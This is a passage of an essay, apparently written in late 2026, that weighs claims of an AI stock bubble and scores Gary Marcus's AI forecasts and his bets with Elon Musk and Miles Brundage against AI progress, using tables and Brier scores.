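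The S&P 500 had a correction (a fall of 10 per cent from its peak). Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100, which contains more technology companies, was briefly in a bear market (a fall of 20 per cent) on 20 November. Nvidia lost nearly half its value before it began to recover.

Reporters attributed the slide mainly to doubts about whether AI could ever earn back what companies were spending on it, the same doubts the sceptics raise. Interest rates also looked likely to rise, which lowers the price of most shares. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned less than two weeks later, and his return helped to lift the market again. Shares outside technology mostly rose on 20 November, so investors were judging AI rather than panicking about the whole market.

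The slide was less severe than the collapse that ended the internet boom, when the Nasdaq composite index lost 78 per cent between 2000 and 2002. Investors were still willing to put large sums into AI during the slide. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, in the largest such sale ever. The price reached $115.10, which valued the company at over $2 trillion, and closed the next day at $88.30.

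At that closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. If investors want a mature company to earn 4% of its value each year, Anthropic will eventually need an annual profit of about $60 billion to justify that price. Whether the price was absurd depends on whether it ever earns that much, which nobody knew in December 2026. A large fall would not prove that there had been a bubble, because the lower price might be the wrong one. A forecast of a crash is also of little use without a date. Marcus warned in his 2023 essay that Nvidia's shares might fall, but anyone who bought them that week would still have more than doubled their money at the low point of November 2026.

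The claim that AI is a bubble that will burst remains unresolved. The sceptics were right that spending far exceeded profits, and by late 2026 many investors agreed with them. A bankruptcy or forced sale at a leading company would be much stronger evidence for the claim than a bad month for shares, but it would still be evidence about prices, not about what AI can do. As Luu points out, if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, people could still use the capabilities of current models, and other companies would make the money.

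## The tests that sceptics set in advance

Most of the forecasts in the eight books have no deadline, so their authors can always say that the forecasts may still come true. Marcus has been more willing than the others to name a date. Since 2022 he has published lists of things he predicts AI won't do by a particular year, and he has offered to bet on some of them.

### Five tests for 2029

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He took AGI to mean intelligence as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person's. To make that checkable, he adapted some predictions that he and Davis had written for someone working with Metaculus, a forecasting site. In 2029, he wrote, AI will not be able to:

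- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
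- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these. Within a week the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and several others had matched Marcus's money, which brought the stake to $500,000, but Musk hadn't replied.

In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must pass all three tests. This requirement fits his definition of AGI, but it made the tests harder two years after he published them. The requirement probably won't decide the result, because people already use the same model to read documents, write programs and prove theorems.

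Readers of Marcus's newsletter found other problems with the wording. One pointed out that AI could fail the kitchen test only because nobody had built a robot with good enough hands. The reader also asked whether the 10,000 lines of code had to be written in one go. A human programmer would expect to test and correct them.

### Ten tasks for 2027

At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress, agreed to bet against Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they set out ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

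Brundage should accept those odds only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91 per cent. Marcus needed only about a 9 per cent chance to make the bet worthwhile, so we can infer much less about his beliefs from his acceptance.

Some of the terms help Brundage. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has built the system. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks such as cooking. A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will have broad discretion over the result.

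The last column of this table is an estimate, since only the judges can settle the bet.

| Task | What success requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Films | Follow an unseen film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Unsettled |
| Novels | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Biographies | Write short lives and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Unsettled |
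| Video games | Learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours, then solve original puzzles in it | Unsettled |
| Legal briefs | Write cogent, persuasive briefs with no invented cases | Not yet reliable |
| Code | The same as in the 2022 list | Length within reach, "bug-free" unproven |
| Books | Write Pulitzer-standard fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | No agreed measure |
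| Screenplays | Write Oscar-standard scripts with little or no human help | No agreed measure |
| Discoveries | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-standard discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable in mathematics |
| Proofs | Put proofs from the literature into checkable form | Probably met |

Brundage needs AI to manage at least eight of the ten tasks. Three require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so AI must manage at least one of those even if it manages the other seven. Hardly any human could manage eight, and one reader commented that these three tasks verge on superintelligence.

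Early in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Gary Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage. They also gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would pass more than two of Marcus's 2022 tests before 2030, so they expected him to lose on that older list. The bet uses a newer list, which has an earlier deadline and includes those three very hard tasks.

### How close AI has come

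**Novels and films.** LLMs already answer the sort of questions about stories that Marcus and Davis asked in 2019. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades other people's forecasts, judged that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task by the end of 2025. Marcus hasn't conceded this, and wrote in his review of 2025 that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, "or maybe any". The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often a model can be wrong and still count as "reliable".

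Films are harder, because a viewer has to combine pictures, speech, music and timing over a couple of hours. In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model analysing the plot of a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton. The model could have drawn on a century of writing about Keaton's films, so this demonstration fell far short of the test. A fair trial would be easy to arrange by showing a model a new comedy before the reviews come out.

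One hallucination is enough to fail either the biography or the legal brief task. Invented cases are now easy to catch, but models still sometimes rely on decisions that a court has set aside, and a brief that does so isn't cogent. The statements in an obituary take longer to check than citations, though a model working from a folder of good sources has less need to guess.

**Video games.** Marcus and Brundage asked for an AI to play a new game and allowed a few hours at most. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, but it took hundreds of hours. The game dates from the 1990s, and the internet is full of guides to it.

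**Code.** Program length is no longer much of an obstacle. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, Epoch AI and METR's test of long programming jobs. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to finish one job that they think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The run cost $251, so the bet's budget for a single task would pay for nearly 4,000 such runs. However, no model could do the hardest jobs, and passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a program is free of bugs. Even an exceptionally careful programmer who averaged one bug per 10,000 lines would fail more often than not. Machine-checked proofs could meet the standard, but only if somebody first specifies everything the program should do.

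**Proofs.** Marcus and Brundage softened this task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The judges would now test an AI on 20 papers that rely only on results in, or close to, existing formal libraries, and the AI would have to get all 20 right. The test is still strict, because an AI that succeeds on 95 per cent of papers would pass only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

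The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is several times longer than all of mathlib, is strong evidence that AI can do this. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Much of that was presumably not in Lean before, so Alpöge and Claude had to add it. But all of it is number theory or close to it, so the 20 papers from different areas would still be worth trying.

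The discoveries task may decide the bet. The Riemann proof probably involved too much human guidance to count. Most of OpenAI's October results involved far less, but before counting them the judges would have to accept mathematics as science and decide what "paradigm-shifting" means.

Marcus seems unlikely to agree that the task is done. His post about the Riemann proof doesn't mention the bet, but in it he doubted that the result was very useful or technically innovative, and called its 250,000 pages "hardly elegant". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge has since admitted the page count was a joke. The real figure is about 60,000, but a proof of that length is still inelegant.

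The tests for books and screenplays are hard to judge, because even the people who award Pulitzers and Oscars disagree about who should win. Marcus and Brundage could ask experienced prize jurors to read manuscripts without knowing who or what wrote them, but their terms don't require it.

### A stranger's kitchen

The kitchen test is the only one of Marcus's five 2022 tests that requires a robot. He based it on a test by Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, in which a robot has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. A cook also has to find the pans, notice spoiled milk and avoid starting a fire.

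Household robots were well short of this when Marcus wrote his forecasts for 2026. He expected domestic robots that year to be "all demo and very little product". The company 1X had begun taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a humanoid robot priced at $20,000, but when the journalist Joanna Stern tried a prototype, a person was controlling it remotely. Another company, Physical Intelligence, had developed more autonomous robots, which could tidy kitchens in homes that weren't in their training data, for instance by putting dishes in the sink.

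A company's video of a robot making breakfast wouldn't be enough to pass the test, because viewers can't tell how many attempts it took or whether someone arranged the kitchen first. The test is still open, with three years left.

The other four 2022 tests are also formally open until 2029, but a system that can do something in 2026 will presumably still be able to do it then. AI looks likely to pass the tests on novels and proofs. It would then need to pass only one more, and the film test looks easier than the ones on cooking and bug-free code. If Musk had taken the bet, Marcus would probably be on course to lose it.

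### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus's yearly forecasts look much more successful. He made 25 for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence forecasts as correct, and gave no count for the other eight.

Some of his 17 forecasts were worth making. He forecast that there would be no AGI, when Musk was predicting AI smarter than any person by about the end of the year. He also said that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but far from reliable. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* gives an example in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website.

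Many of his other forecasts were very safe. In nine of the 17, he mainly predicted that something would "continue", such as hallucinations, light regulation in the United States or copyright lawsuits. Such lawsuits usually take years, so it was very unlikely that they would all end by December. He also forecast that AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce within twelve months, which few people would have disputed.

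Vague wording also makes some forecasts hard to score. Marcus said that driverless cars would stay in a modest number of cities, "mainly in the West, mainly in good weather". The number of cities was modest, but Baidu was running driverless taxis in several Chinese cities, so the forecast is doubtful if "the West" means Western countries. It holds up better if he meant the western United States. His list of predictions for 2029, which Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* turns into a betting market, includes one that human experts will far outclass AI in "plenty of jobs". Judges could disagree about whether a few hundred such jobs would be plenty.

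The annual State of AI Report scores its own forecasts by a stricter rule, counting every condition in a forecast, not just the easiest. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the State of AI Report marked two of last year's ten forecasts right, five partly right and three wrong. That looks far worse than Marcus's count, but the forecasts were also bolder. One was that a backlash against data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections.

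Marcus's eight less confident forecasts were also bolder. He said that 2025 "could well be" the year AI companies' valuations began to fall, but they rose. He also thought generative AI might play an important part in a large cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. If that campaign counts as large, this forecast, which isn't among the 16, was one of his best of the year.

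He does admit mistakes. In his review of 2024, he said he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted OpenAI would raise another large funding round.

His list for 2026 is shorter. These are most of its forecasts, with their position in early December:

| Forecast | Position |
|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Holding for 2026, by his 2022 definition |
| Domestic robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Open |
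| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate | Too vague to score |
| 2025 will be known as the year of the peak bubble | Failing |
| A backlash will grow, and AI will be an issue in the midterms | Borne out |
| These forecasts will be less accurate than last year's | Open |

The bubble forecast is failing because Nvidia and the wider American market reached record highs in October 2026. Marcus had said that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes it hard to say what would have refuted him. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, written on 13 November, he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He also wrote that Anthropic, which had hoped to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. A week later, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the close of its second day of trading.

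Marcus's AGI forecast contradicts the State of AI Report, whose latest list ends with "AGI 2027". According to Lee, the report doesn't define AGI. Marcus published a definition and a set of tests years ago, so people can check his forecast.

The last forecast in the table needs some care. If most of the others fail, it comes true, so Marcus can't get everything wrong.

### Letting someone else do the marking

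Forecasters shouldn't be the only judges of their own work, but outside scores of Marcus's claims have problems too. The largest outside assessment, davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, used Claude and ChatGPT to score 2,218 claims from 474 newsletter posts against the evidence up to 2 March 2026. It rates his specific, technical criticisms highest.

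No person checked the verdicts. In a discussion on the news site frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that having an LLM score claims about LLMs is circular, and invited readers to spot-check the data. The main results come from Claude's scores, which rest on the model's judgement without a published table of evidence.

LLM judges also disagree with one another. Lenz, a fact-checking company, asked five frontier models to rate about 1,000 claims on a five-step scale from true to false. The models were not unanimous on 63 per cent of the claims, and on 23 per cent at least two models differed by two or more steps.

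One person in the frontpage discussion objected that the analysis scores Marcus's claims separately, even though he often uses a narrow claim to support a broad one. In 2023 he was right that chatbots would continue to hallucinate, but wrong that this would deter most customers. Counting those as one hit and one miss doesn't show that his inference from the first claim to the second failed.

The result can also depend on which forecasts are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" predictions, and found in September that only one of the five it could settle had come true. Taylor also found that most of the forecasts she graded had overestimated AI, but warned that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be optimists. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looked at superforecasters,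 experts and the public as well as company leaders. Over 18 months, progress was faster than nearly everyone in the first three groups had expected. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

### Precision and confidence

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that people deserve credit for precise forecasts even when they turn out to be wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made such a forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. Both Taylor and AI Forecast Ledger marked this as a miss. But because he gave a number and a date, anyone can see how far off he was, which would be impossible if he had said only that AI would write "more and more" code. Anthropic reported reaching 90 per cent for its own code in September 2026,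 a year after his deadline, and most other companies were presumably further behind.

Forecasts should be scored on accuracy as well as precision, or people could earn credit by announcing exact dates at random. A forecaster who was certain of an event that didn't happen should lose more than one who gave it a 60 per cent chance. The Brier score, which ForecastBench uses to compare LLMs with people, does this by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

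Brundage's odds imply at least a 91 per cent probability that he will win his bet, while the Metaculus forecast was 17 per cent.

| Forecast that Brundage wins | Score if he wins | Score if he loses |
|---|---|---|
| 91% (Brundage) | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 17% (Metaculus) | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Brundage will score either extremely well or extremely badly. Marcus gets no score because he never said how likely he thought he was to win.

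The score also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100 per cent instead, her expected score worsens to 0.30.

If "high confidence" meant 90 per cent, Marcus's 16 correct predictions out of 17 would give him an average Brier score of (16 × 0.01 + 0.81)/17, or about 0.06. That is an excellent score, but anybody who put 90 per cent on the same safe statements would have got it too. The Brier score measures skill only when several people answer the same questions and some of the questions are hard.

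It can also be harsh on people who are nearly right. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so he scored 0.36, which is worse than a coin toss. AI then helped to solve two of those problems in 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still didn't expect one until 2035. McLau was much closer than those forecasters, but he gets no credit for that when the question covers only 2025. Asking for a separate probability for each year would fix this and would suit Marcus's ten tasks.
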